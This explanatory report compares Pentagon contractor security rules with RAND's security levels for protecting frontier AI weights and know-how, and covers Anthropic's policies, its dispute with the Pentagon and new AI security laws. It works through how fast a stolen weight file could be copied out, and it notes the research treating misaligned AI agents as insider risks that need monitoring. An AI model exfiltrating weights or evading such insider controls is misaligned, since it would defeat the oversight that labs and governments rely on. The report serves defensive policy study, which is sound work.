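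Anyone who can run stolen weights can use them immediately. A thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to use stolen know-how, but can then apply it to improve one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Their main defense is to divide know-how into compartments, so that few people or computers hold all of it. The levels for know-how add to the protections for weights:

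- Level 1 adds a few basic measures, such as software that detects intruders.
- Level 2 limits sensitive research to the teams that need it and sets exit procedures for departing staff.
- Level 3 creates formal compartments, bans personal devices and removable media for AI research, and monitors staff for unusual behavior.
- Level 4 separates compartments with encryption, restricts international travel, requires staff to report certain relationships and allows remote work only from approved places.
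- Level 5 bans remote work on protected know-how, keeps anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments, and requires government clearances or equivalent vetting for some information. It also includes living quarters on site.

Level 3 is within the range of what security-conscious defense contractors already do, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The top two levels would change how a lab works, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. A lab could reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its know-how, but a rival might then learn how to build the next model even if the weights stayed secure.

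Some of the experts with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that physical measures such as soundproofing were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential for defending against states. Each group may have been thinking of the attacks it knew best.

### What Anthropic has promised

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which include security controls for model weights and measures against misuse.

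Despite its similar name, ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, not just those working for a state (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's actual security may go beyond its standard. Its 2024 plans for ASL-3 included an insider-threat program, approval by several people for access to weights, and decoy weights to catch intruders, but Anthropic described those plans as non-binding.

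The July policy mentions RAND's SL4 only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need roughly that level of security once AI could replace the scarce experts required to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate the work of top research teams. It does not commit to meeting the recommendation on its own, because a careful company that paused to improve its security might fall behind less careful ones.

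In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI analyzes the February 2026 rewrite that introduced this approach and judges that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) also sets out goals, which the company distinguishes from firm commitments. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to check them for signs of theft or sabotage. By July 1, 2027, it aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

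According to the roadmap, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes, mostly to learn how much they would reduce productivity, but it had not focused on the matching physical security. It now plans to run some trained models in isolated environments in the near future.

Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The SL5 Standard was written mainly for labs approaching that point, but the task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. The deadline for Anthropic's list of security improvements is also later than early 2027, although the company expects to have met most of its goals by then.

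### How secure the labs are

None of these commitments or goals measures how hard it would be to steal a model. Anthropic has published its own assessments since February 2026, when it issued its first Risk Report under the new policy. Anthropic leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers, which is sensible but makes its security hard for outsiders to judge.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay in an AI security newsletter, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. If that is right, they could probably stop criminal groups and most insiders but not a state. The rating is an outsider's opinion and is not based on an inspection.

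The known incidents do little to settle the question. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, the kind of loss that the levels for know-how are meant to prevent.

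*Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which unauthorized users reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. This is less serious than copying the model's weights, because the lab can cut off access. But the case shows how a supplier can weaken a lab's security.

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on that model's answers. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, among its 38 attack techniques. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among Chinese labs accused of copying its models. Securing the weights would not prevent distillation, because the attacker needs only the answers that the lab sells.

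The levels may also need updating. In 2024, RAND defined its attackers by their staff and budget, and warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national program to reach SL5, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. If ten people with AI can do what once took a hundred, security designed to stop criminal groups may no longer stop them.

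## Whether contractor controls would stop the theft of model weights

The easiest way to compare the Pentagon's contractor rules with RAND's security levels is to apply both to the same file.

Suppose a lab keeps a 2-terabyte weight file on a cluster that serves the model to customers over the internet. About 300 employees, and AI agents that write and run code for them, can reach the cluster to run experiments or maintain it. Defense rules normally wouldn't cover the file, because the lab made it for its own business. But suppose the lab decided to protect it as if it were CUI or classified information.

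A thief could run a stolen copy of the model cheaply. RAND put the cost of computing in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief would need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

### The rules side by side

The CMMC columns in the table below come from DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Model Overview* (2024), which lists every requirement. The Level 3 column lists only the requirements added to Level 2. The classified column combines the NISPOM rules with federal standards that Thiergart and colleagues describe. Actual classified systems vary because a government official authorizes each one. The gaps are inferred from comparing the texts and are not findings by RAND or the Pentagon.

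| Safeguard | CMMC Level 2 | CMMC Level 3 adds | Approved classified system | Matching RAND safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the file | Least privilege, separate duties, multi-factor authentication | Only devices the company owns, provides or issues | A clearance and a need to know | SL3: staff use the weights only through software that resists copying | An authorized user may be able to copy the whole file |
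| Outbound data | Block connections by default and allow exceptions | Secure tools for transfers between security zones | No open internet connection; controlled transfers | SL4: hardware limits on the output rate | No set limit on how much data an approved connection can carry |
| Encryption during use | Encryption in transit, protection in storage | Nothing | Approved encryption, mainly for storage and network links | SL4: confidential computing | The weights can be unencrypted in memory while the model runs |
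| Chips and firmware | An inventory and secure settings | A supply-chain risk plan; integrity checks on critical software | Startup checks on equipment that supports them | SL4: audits of hardware's source code; SL5: only highly trusted suppliers | AI chips need not protect the weights from the computer they are attached to |
| Physical access | Entry limits, visitor escorts, entry logs | Nothing | An approved area, or a SCIF for SCI | SL4: no phones or laptops nearby; SL5: armed guards, and nobody works alone | CMMC lets one authorized person be alone with the servers |
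| Insiders | Screening and training | Action when damaging information about someone emerges | Clearances, continuous vetting, an insider-threat program | SL3: an insider-threat program; SL4: a stricter program for people with direct access to weights | CMMC doesn't say what screening must include; AI agents mostly fall outside insider rules |
| Detection | Logs and traffic monitoring | A 24-hour security center and searches for hidden intruders | Monitoring of users' activity | SL3: decoy weights; SL4: logs that nobody can edit and repeated attempts to get the weights out | CMMC doesn't require a test of whether the weights can get out |

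### People who are allowed in

Under Level 2, the lab would have to decide which of its 300 employees need the file. But an engineer who needs the file might still be able to copy it. A classified system has the same weakness, although the engineer would have a clearance.

Under SL3, people can use a model without being able to read its weights. For example, researchers can train the model further by sending it data and getting back results, without opening the weights file. RAND warns that even a narrow interface can leak. If a program returns a single weight on request, someone can run it repeatedly until they have every weight. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work give full access to the weights, so a lab would have to replace these tools or use them only on an isolated network.

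RAND also suggests limiting how many people can access the weights. Up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights with capped output, up to 50 could have direct access on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, and others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. CMMC sets no numerical limit, so a strict manager could use "least privilege" to cut the 300 employees to 20, while a lenient one could conclude that most of them need access.

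Level 2's screening requirement is similarly open-ended, and a quick criminal-record check might satisfy it. At SL3, people with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months. The SL4 program is modeled on the one for people who work with nuclear weapons. Colleagues can also spot warning signs. RAND cites a Pentagon study of employees convicted of taking information, which found that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

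According to *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), AI agents can now have much the same access as staff, but most insider rules define an insider as a person or as "personnel". CMMC partly covers agents. DoD's access requirements include "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", so a lab would have to identify its agents and limit what they can reach. But the screening requirement covers only "individuals", and a background check would make no sense for software. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing agents for harmful behavior, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if the other measures fail.

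### Weights in use

Contractors mostly keep CUI in documents and drawings, which stay in storage until someone opens them. The weights on a busy cluster are in use all day. Encrypting them in storage and in transit, as a careful Level 2 company would, doesn't protect the copy in the chips' memory.

Confidential computing is meant to protect that copy. The chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, but in 2024 the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. CMMC does not require confidential computing.

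The chips also have to be trustworthy. RAND identifies network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap in hardware auditing. Level 3 requires a plan for supply-chain risks, updated at least once a year, but a lab with an excellent plan could still have to buy the same chips as everyone else. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker fully controls the host computer. Firmware is the built-in software that runs a chip's other protections, so an attacker who replaced it could turn them off. The federal standard for classified systems requires startup checks only on components that support them, so a chip that doesn't support them might be acceptable.

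Most of these hardware protections depend on chipmakers. A lab could meet every contractor rule and still be unable to buy what SL4 requires.

### How long copying the file would take

Level 2 requires a company to block any network traffic it has no reason to allow. According to NIST's explanation, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, the rule covers outbound traffic and should leave only connections that are "essential and approved". The cluster's connection to its customers meets both conditions, so the rule would allow it. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data center, the whole weights file could leave through that connection in 27 minutes.

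None of the 110 requirements in Level 2 or the 24 in Level 3 limits how fast data can leave. The lab could set its own limit under the requirement to control the flow of CUI, but it doesn't have to. One control in the government's catalog for federal systems requires an organization to prevent and test for exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data, but doesn't specify a rate. An official authorizing a classified system could impose a limit, but would have to choose the number.

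There is a good reason the NIST standards behind CMMC don't limit how much data can leave a network. They are mainly meant to protect ordinary files, and a 10-megabyte drawing would get through almost any limit that still let people work.

RAND gives two limits that could apply to the whole system. At SL4, it suggests that the data leaving in a year should be no more than about 5 percent of the size of the weights, which is 100 gigabytes for this file. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes a month can leave the isolated network by any route, including on disks. The time needed to copy the file is its size divided by the limit:

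| Limit on outbound data | Full file (2,000 GB) | Compressed copy (500 GB) | One-tenth (200 GB) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None, at 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| SL5: 50 GB a month | 3 years 4 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| SL4: 5 percent a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |

The smaller sizes matter because a thief may not need the full file. If the lab stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief could round each one to 4 bits, take a quarter of the data and still have a model that works fairly well. Some models are also divided into parts that may be useful separately. RAND therefore advises labs to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual file size.

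The SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for this file because it is a fixed amount rather than a percentage of the file's size. The two limits would be equal for a 12-terabyte file. An SL5 lab would also have to keep the SL4 limit on its network connections, and several people would have to approve anything that left the isolated network. Even so, four months is a short delay for a state that can spend years on an operation.

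The SL4 limit would be far too low for a popular chatbot. Spread evenly over a year, 100 gigabytes is about 3.2 kilobytes per second, or roughly 530 words of plain text, which all the cluster's customers would have to share. The lab could run many clusters with a separate limit for each, but every cluster would need its own copy of the weights. A thief who got into ten of them could take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in a tenth of the time.

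RAND says that choosing the right percentage needs more research, and Thiergart and colleagues do not specify one. They suggest ways to reduce how much data has to leave, such as sending only the model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning. A lab could also choose a looser limit. At 1 megabyte per second, the full file would take 23 days to send and the one-tenth version a little over two. That might be enough time to stop a theft, if someone noticed it.

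Without a rate limit, an intruder could copy out the weights in less than an hour, so detecting the theft quickly is essential. Level 3 requires a response team that the company can deploy within 24 hours. That is reasonable for an intruder who spends weeks exploring a network, but too slow for a theft this fast. Level 3 also requires a penetration test at least once a year, but doesn't require the testers to try to steal the most valuable file. At SL4, the lab runs software inside the protected system that continually tries to copy itself out to the internet. If it succeeds, the lab knows there is a way out.

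### Level 2 and ordinary criminals

CMMC Level 2 seems to be a useful minimum defense against criminals, though this is an inference. RAND expected Level 3 to be useful against persistent attackers who don't work for a state, but did not say how well Level 2 would work alone.

Some of the attacks that RAND describes show why basic controls help. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012, and reportedly made $5.9 million. A company that fixed known flaws promptly, as Level 2 requires, would have been a much harder target. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer, through a software flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Level 3 might have helped, because it allows only equipment that a company owns, provides or issues to connect to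 the company's systems.

But Level 2 also has weaknesses that criminals already exploit. It requires multi-factor authentication but not hardware keys, which SL2 requires because they resist phishing. RAND reports that for $400 a month, criminals could rent a phishing service that defeats other kinds of multi-factor authentication. Lapsus$, a loosely organized group that included teenagers, used targeted phishing and hijacked phone numbers, among other methods, to get into Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and other large companies. A lab could meet Level 2 and still lack the protection SL2 requires against phishing, one of the most common attacks.

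Prompt patching also doesn't protect against a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Zero-days sell for $10,000 to $2.5 million, according to RAND, and the criminal groups that SL3 is meant to stop can have up to $1 million to spend. SL3 requires two independent layers of security partly for this reason. Level 2 has no equivalent rule, so a well-funded criminal could reach the weights by exploiting a single zero-day.

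Level 2 would stop many thieves who rely on old flaws and careless companies. It would do less against skilled criminals, and an employee with permission to read the weights could probably take them. A lab that has none of these measures should start with them, but a Level 2 certificate would not show that its weights are safe from crime in general.

### Classified rules and a public service

Classified-network rules suit stored weights much better. A lab could keep its backups and unreleased models in a guarded room, on machines with no outside connection, and few people would need to go in. For data that has to leave, SL5 limits each disk's capacity to a hundredth of the size of the weights, so a thief would have to carry out at least 100 disks to take the 2-terabyte file.

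Applying the same rules to the customer cluster would disconnect the customers, so both of the main designs for SL5 keep public customers off an isolated network. RAND would use that network for training and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights. It would serve the public from its proposed tamper-resistant devices, though it knew of no working version in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues exclude public customers because they expect a lab close to automating its research to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it.

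That is a sensible plan for a model the lab keeps to itself, but it does nothing for the copy on the customer cluster.

The classified rules are hard to apply to a model offered over the open internet, because a lab can't require the general public to go through vetting and connect from approved machines. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models already run on classified Pentagon networks. Every user there meets both requirements. This suggests that the classified rules could protect a model offered only to such users, or to the lab's own researchers if they accepted similar restrictions.

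### Know-how

Know-how is harder to contain than weights, partly because it is so compact. RAND also points out that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need its weights, including those who improve the model and those who make it run faster.

A rate limit would be almost useless against the theft of research documents. A 100-kilobyte document describing a new training method could leave in about half a minute under the SL4 limit of 3.2 kilobytes per second. A thousand such documents would use only 0.2 percent of one month's allowance under SL5, although the people who approve SL5 transfers might notice them.

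CMMC would give the document some protection, for example by restricting who can open it and monitoring outbound traffic. It would do very little about a researcher who learned the method and then left, because its rule on departing staff protects only the company's systems.

The classified rules protect know-how better because their need-to-know requirements restrict what each person may learn. A lab that copied this approach could limit knowledge of a new training method to the 15 people working on it, but the other 285 employees in the example could not build on it.

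## AI labs as classified contractors, 2024 to 2026

Several frontier labs have joined the defense security system in the usual way, by selling to the Pentagon. Anthropic holds, or held, a Top Secret facility clearance. DCSA granted it after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which lists the clearance among the undisputed facts. A facility clearance protects the government's secrets but does not cover most of a lab's own.

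### Which labs do classified work

Anthropic first reached classified networks through contractors such as Palantir, which have built its Claude models into classified systems at the Pentagon and other agencies since 2024, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it was the first frontier lab on those networks (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, which The Washington Times (2025) reported could be used only by people working in classified environments.

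In July 2025, the Pentagon signed its first direct agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling.

On May 1, 2026, after falling out with Anthropic, the Pentagon announced agreements to put other companies' AI on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7 in the Pentagon's ranking of cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they hold. Level 6 covers data up to Secret, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for more sensitive systems. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the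 details.

A lab can supply its model to a cleared contractor and never see anything classified, so a model's presence on a classified network doesn't show that its maker has a facility clearance. The government doesn't publish a list of cleared companies, so outsiders have to rely on court papers, company statements and job adverts.

OpenAI has advertised for an *Industrial Security Lead* to help it comply with the NISPOM and ICD 705, get secure rooms accredited, manage personnel clearances and run an insider-threat program. The company wants someone who already has a Top Secret clearance with SCI access and has passed a polygraph. OpenAI is clearly building a program for classified work, but the advert doesn't state whether the company itself has a facility clearance. SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon did classified work long before the May agreements, but that doesn't show which of their AI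 teams a clearance covers.

It is also not public how many employees at each lab hold clearances, which buildings DCSA has approved, or what conditions it set on foreign investors.

### What a lab's clearance covers

Suppose the lab from the previous section, with its 2-terabyte weight file and 300 employees who can reach the cluster, wins a Top Secret contract. Twelve of those employees will work on it. The clearance would affect the lab as follows:

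| Part of the lab | Does the clearance cover it? |
|---|---|
| The senior manager and the security and insider-threat officials | Yes, they need personal clearances |
| The 12 employees on the contract | Yes, they need clearances and a need to know |
| The room where they keep classified material | Yes, after DCSA approves it separately |
| The computers that process classified information | Yes, after the government authorizes them |
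| The training cluster | No, unless it processes classified information |
| The commercial copy of the weights | No |
| The other 288 employees | No |

DCSA could give this lab its top rating without looking at the cluster. Reviewers might notice poor security elsewhere in the company, and some of the lab's habits might improve as its staff got used to the rules. But the NISPOM would not require the lab to vet the 288 or limit how fast data can leave the cluster.

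The copy of a model on a classified network gets much better protection, though not mainly from the lab. On Pentagon systems, Anthropic only supplied the model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new version before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic could not open, change or shut down the model, or see what people typed into it.

In April 2026, outsiders reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The reported breach shows that a clearance is little evidence of security in the rest of a company. DCSA had judged Anthropic fit to hold Top Secret information, but it had not certified the security of every supplier that could use an Anthropic model.

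### The off-the-shelf exemption

A lab that sells the Pentagon only its ordinary product may not have to follow even the rules for unclassified information, because those rules exempt contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items. The Federal Acquisition Regulation defines these as products that a company sells in substantial quantities on the open market and offers to the government without modification.

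The exemption makes sense for office chairs, because the Pentagon gives the manufacturer no sensitive information to protect when it orders them. It makes less sense for an AI model, because the product itself contains the valuable secret. If a lab sold the Pentagon a standard model to install on the Pentagon's own computers, the sale could qualify for the exemption even if the model's weights, once stolen, would be worth billions of dollars to a foreign government.

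Hosted access may count as a service and so fall outside the exemption. The Pentagon requires separate approval for cloud services that handle its sensitive data. In June 2025, Claude received authorization for Impact Levels 4 and 5, which the district court describes as the highest levels for unclassified information and controlled unclassified information. The authorization doesn't extend to a separate cluster serving the public.

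Customized models probably don't qualify for the exemption. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude Gov on the open market, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early Pentagon use of other "military-tuned" models. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that developers have used Pentagon data to fine-tune models. If that data included CUI, the resulting weights might be CUI too.

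### Foreign governments as investors

Frontier labs need a lot of capital, and some of it comes from foreign states. In 2024, a subsidiary of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, bought about $500 million of Anthropic stock from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The shares amounted to a few percent of the company at the time and reportedly carried no voting rights.

Such a stake would not normally stop a lab from getting a facility clearance, because a fund with a few percent, no vote and no right to a board seat has little power over the company. If DCSA wanted protection anyway, a board resolution would probably be enough, as in its example of a British investor with 10 percent. If the fund could name a director, the lab would probably need a security control agreement.

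A state that financed a lab's data centers but owned no shares might have more influence over the lab than a stake like Mubadala's would give it. Several small investors from one country could also have more influence together than any of them would alone.

DCSA must have considered any foreign investors Anthropic had before clearing the company, but the agency's conclusions are not public. Even under a strict agreement, an investor could receive confidential briefings on the lab's next commercial model unless the lab chose not to give them.

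### The break between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon ended its relationship with Anthropic, the lab that had done the most classified work, in a dispute over how the military could use Claude.

The Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and in fall 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. DCSA had granted Anthropic's facility clearance while the two limits were in place.

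On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed in early March, and Pentagon offices got 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

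The Pentagon could have handled the contract through ordinary procurement channels, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out. Instead, it relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but it later dropped the claim that the company could access a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin struck down the designation under one of the laws, along with the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

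On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in systems run by the Pentagon or its contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

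In September, slightly past the 180 days, the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude and planned to finish by October. Palantir's technology chief said in October that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

### What happens to security duties when a contract ends

The Pentagon's stated worry was that Anthropic might tamper with its own model, not that a foreign government might steal it. But its break with Anthropic shows that security rules set by contract can lapse when the contract ends.

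When the work ends, a company has to return or dispose of its classified material, and cleared employees remain bound by the secrecy agreements they signed. If the lab still has CUI from the contract, it should have to protect it until it is gone. The government also has duties, because it or its contractors hold copies of the lab's weights. A careful contract would specify who deletes those copies and how they prove it.

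The facility clearance is less durable. DCSA can end it once Anthropic no longer needs access to classified information. Another agency or a cleared contractor could give Anthropic a reason to keep it, and the press reported in April 2026 that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was deploying Mythos. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic still has the clearance. If Anthropic lost it, DCSA's reviews would stop, but the company would continue to train models at least as valuable as those it had supplied before.

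The end of the contract would not weaken protection of Anthropic's commercial weights and know-how, because the contract never covered them. If the Pentagon had used the contract to require RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) for all of Anthropic's models, that requirement would probably have ended with the contract unless its terms said otherwise, even though the disagreement that ended it was unrelated to theft.

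A lab could also turn down a contract because the security terms were too expensive. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year on average, and slower research or a redesigned cluster could easily cost a frontier lab more than that. The Pentagon has several other suppliers and can manage without one lab, but it would then lose the power to set security rules for that lab's models by contract.

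The threat to cut Anthropic off from every defense contractor was much more powerful. According to evidence the government did not rebut, it could have reduced the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The California court found that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a broad ban, so the government can't count on the same threat to enforce security rules.

More contracts could now end the way Anthropic's did. NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum, requires national security agencies to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

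## Proposals and laws to extend contractor rules to AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Security rules in a contract apply only to the companies that sign it, and usually only while it lasts. Since 2024, several writers have proposed ways for the government to secure frontier labs whether or not they do defense work. Congress and the White House have also acted, but mostly through contracts and offers of help.

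### The proposals

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that labs should guard their most advanced work like the plans for a stealth bomber. His *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, calls for isolated data centers with the physical security of a military base. Researchers would work in SCIFs, hold clearances and accept constant monitoring, and the NSA or a similar agency would keep trying to break in to test the defenses. The clusters that run finished models would need the same protection as training clusters.

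Aschenbrenner thought labs could achieve this only with the government's help, partly because the government can vet people intensively and threaten leakers with prison. Stealing trade secrets is already a federal crime, however, and he mentions the arrest of a Chinese national accused of taking AI code from Google. But a lab can't order a government background check on its own.

He considered protecting know-how more urgent than protecting weights, and predicted that labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, but the prediction is hard to check because a successful theft might never become public. He was more hopeful that companies could defend themselves alone against ordinary industrial espionage. He noted that some trading firms keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

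*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, asserts that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. It examines how the government might secure a national project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

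In 2025, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a less drastic plan by Nevo. Under it, the government would spend two to three years developing the tools for SL5, so that labs or agencies could adopt them quickly if needed. DCSA would help design background screening for lab staff. The Defense or Energy Department would build small secure data centers and then full-scale ones, which the government would own and run with private partners, for tens of billions of dollars. Every three months, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems to test their defenses.

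In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), the political scientist Arnold proposes the largest change to the law. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to be open about safety, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and newest methods. For high-risk models, a new classification system would make the models and the methods for building them state secrets. Staff would need clearances, and the government would audit the data centers. Arnold would set the thresholds by abilities such as autonomous decision-making and strategic planning, which may be harder to assess than a document's subject.

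*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) first proposes that companies voluntarily list every model they use internally, including versions without safety restrictions, and protect the riskier ones more strongly than their public products. According to the essay, there is no sign that the government will force labs to act.

### Section 1513

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, directs the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires, and to require contractors to follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

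The section's definition of covered technology includes much that the definitions of CUI and FCI leave out. It covers an acquired system's source code, model weights, development data and evaluation software, along with "details of any methods and algorithms" behind it. It makes no exception for a system that a lab built with its own money. The rules cover companies that develop, deploy, store or host this technology under an agreement with the Pentagon, so they could apply to cloud providers as well as labs.

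Suppose the lab with the 2-terabyte weight file agrees to host its model for the Pentagon. The text suggests the following coverage:

| Asset | Does Section 1513 cover it? |
|---|---|
| The copy that the lab runs for the Pentagon | Yes |
| The identical copy on the commercial cluster | Unclear |
| The methods the lab used to develop the model | Yes |
| A newer model that the lab uses only internally | No, unless the Pentagon acquires it too |

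The definition covers the weights of a system the Pentagon acquires but does not specify which copy, so it is unclear whether the rules apply to the company's commercial copy. Protecting only one of two identical files would do little against theft, which supports a broad reading. But Congress wanted the rules "narrowly tailored" to the work a company does, so the Pentagon could reasonably limit them to its own copy. Even a broad reading would leave out the internal models that *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes protecting first.

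The framework must prioritize the most capable systems and match the protection to the harm that theft or tampering could do. Its strictest tier must provide protection similar to that for "national security systems", a legal category that includes classified networks. The only insider risk the text mentions is from the Defense Department's own workforce. The department could add rules for lab employees, since the framework must cover all relevant aspects of security, but Congress didn't specify them.

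Before imposing requirements, the secretary must consider their costs and benefits, including their effect on American technological leadership, and specifically weigh any slowing of AI development against the reduction in risk. Congress set no formula for this, so the result will depend largely on who makes the judgment. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a January 2026 strategy memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins". *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that the strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to target anything that slows AI down. The board could easily see a costly security rule as a barrier.

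Two related sections impose no requirements on labs' commercial systems. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the AI that the Pentagon itself uses. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The guidance could be useful to any lab, including one with no Pentagon contract, but it isn't binding.

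### Deadlines and the 2027 bill

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The framework must contain its own timetable, along with a budget and measures of effectiveness. The Pentagon had to give Congress a progress report by June 16, 2026, the only date the section fixes, but the law does not require it to publish the report. In July, Basumallik and colleagues still listed the framework among the developments to watch.

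The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of CMMC less than a month after that date. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on existing programs, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible", but the suspension removed outside assessment and Level 3, the two parts of CMMC that would have been most useful for this. The Pentagon can still amend DFARS directly or "take other similar action" without waiting for CMMC's redesign. That might mean adding terms to the handful of contracts it has with frontier labs. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) advises contractors to follow the work closely, because CMMC caught many of them unprepared despite its slow rollout.

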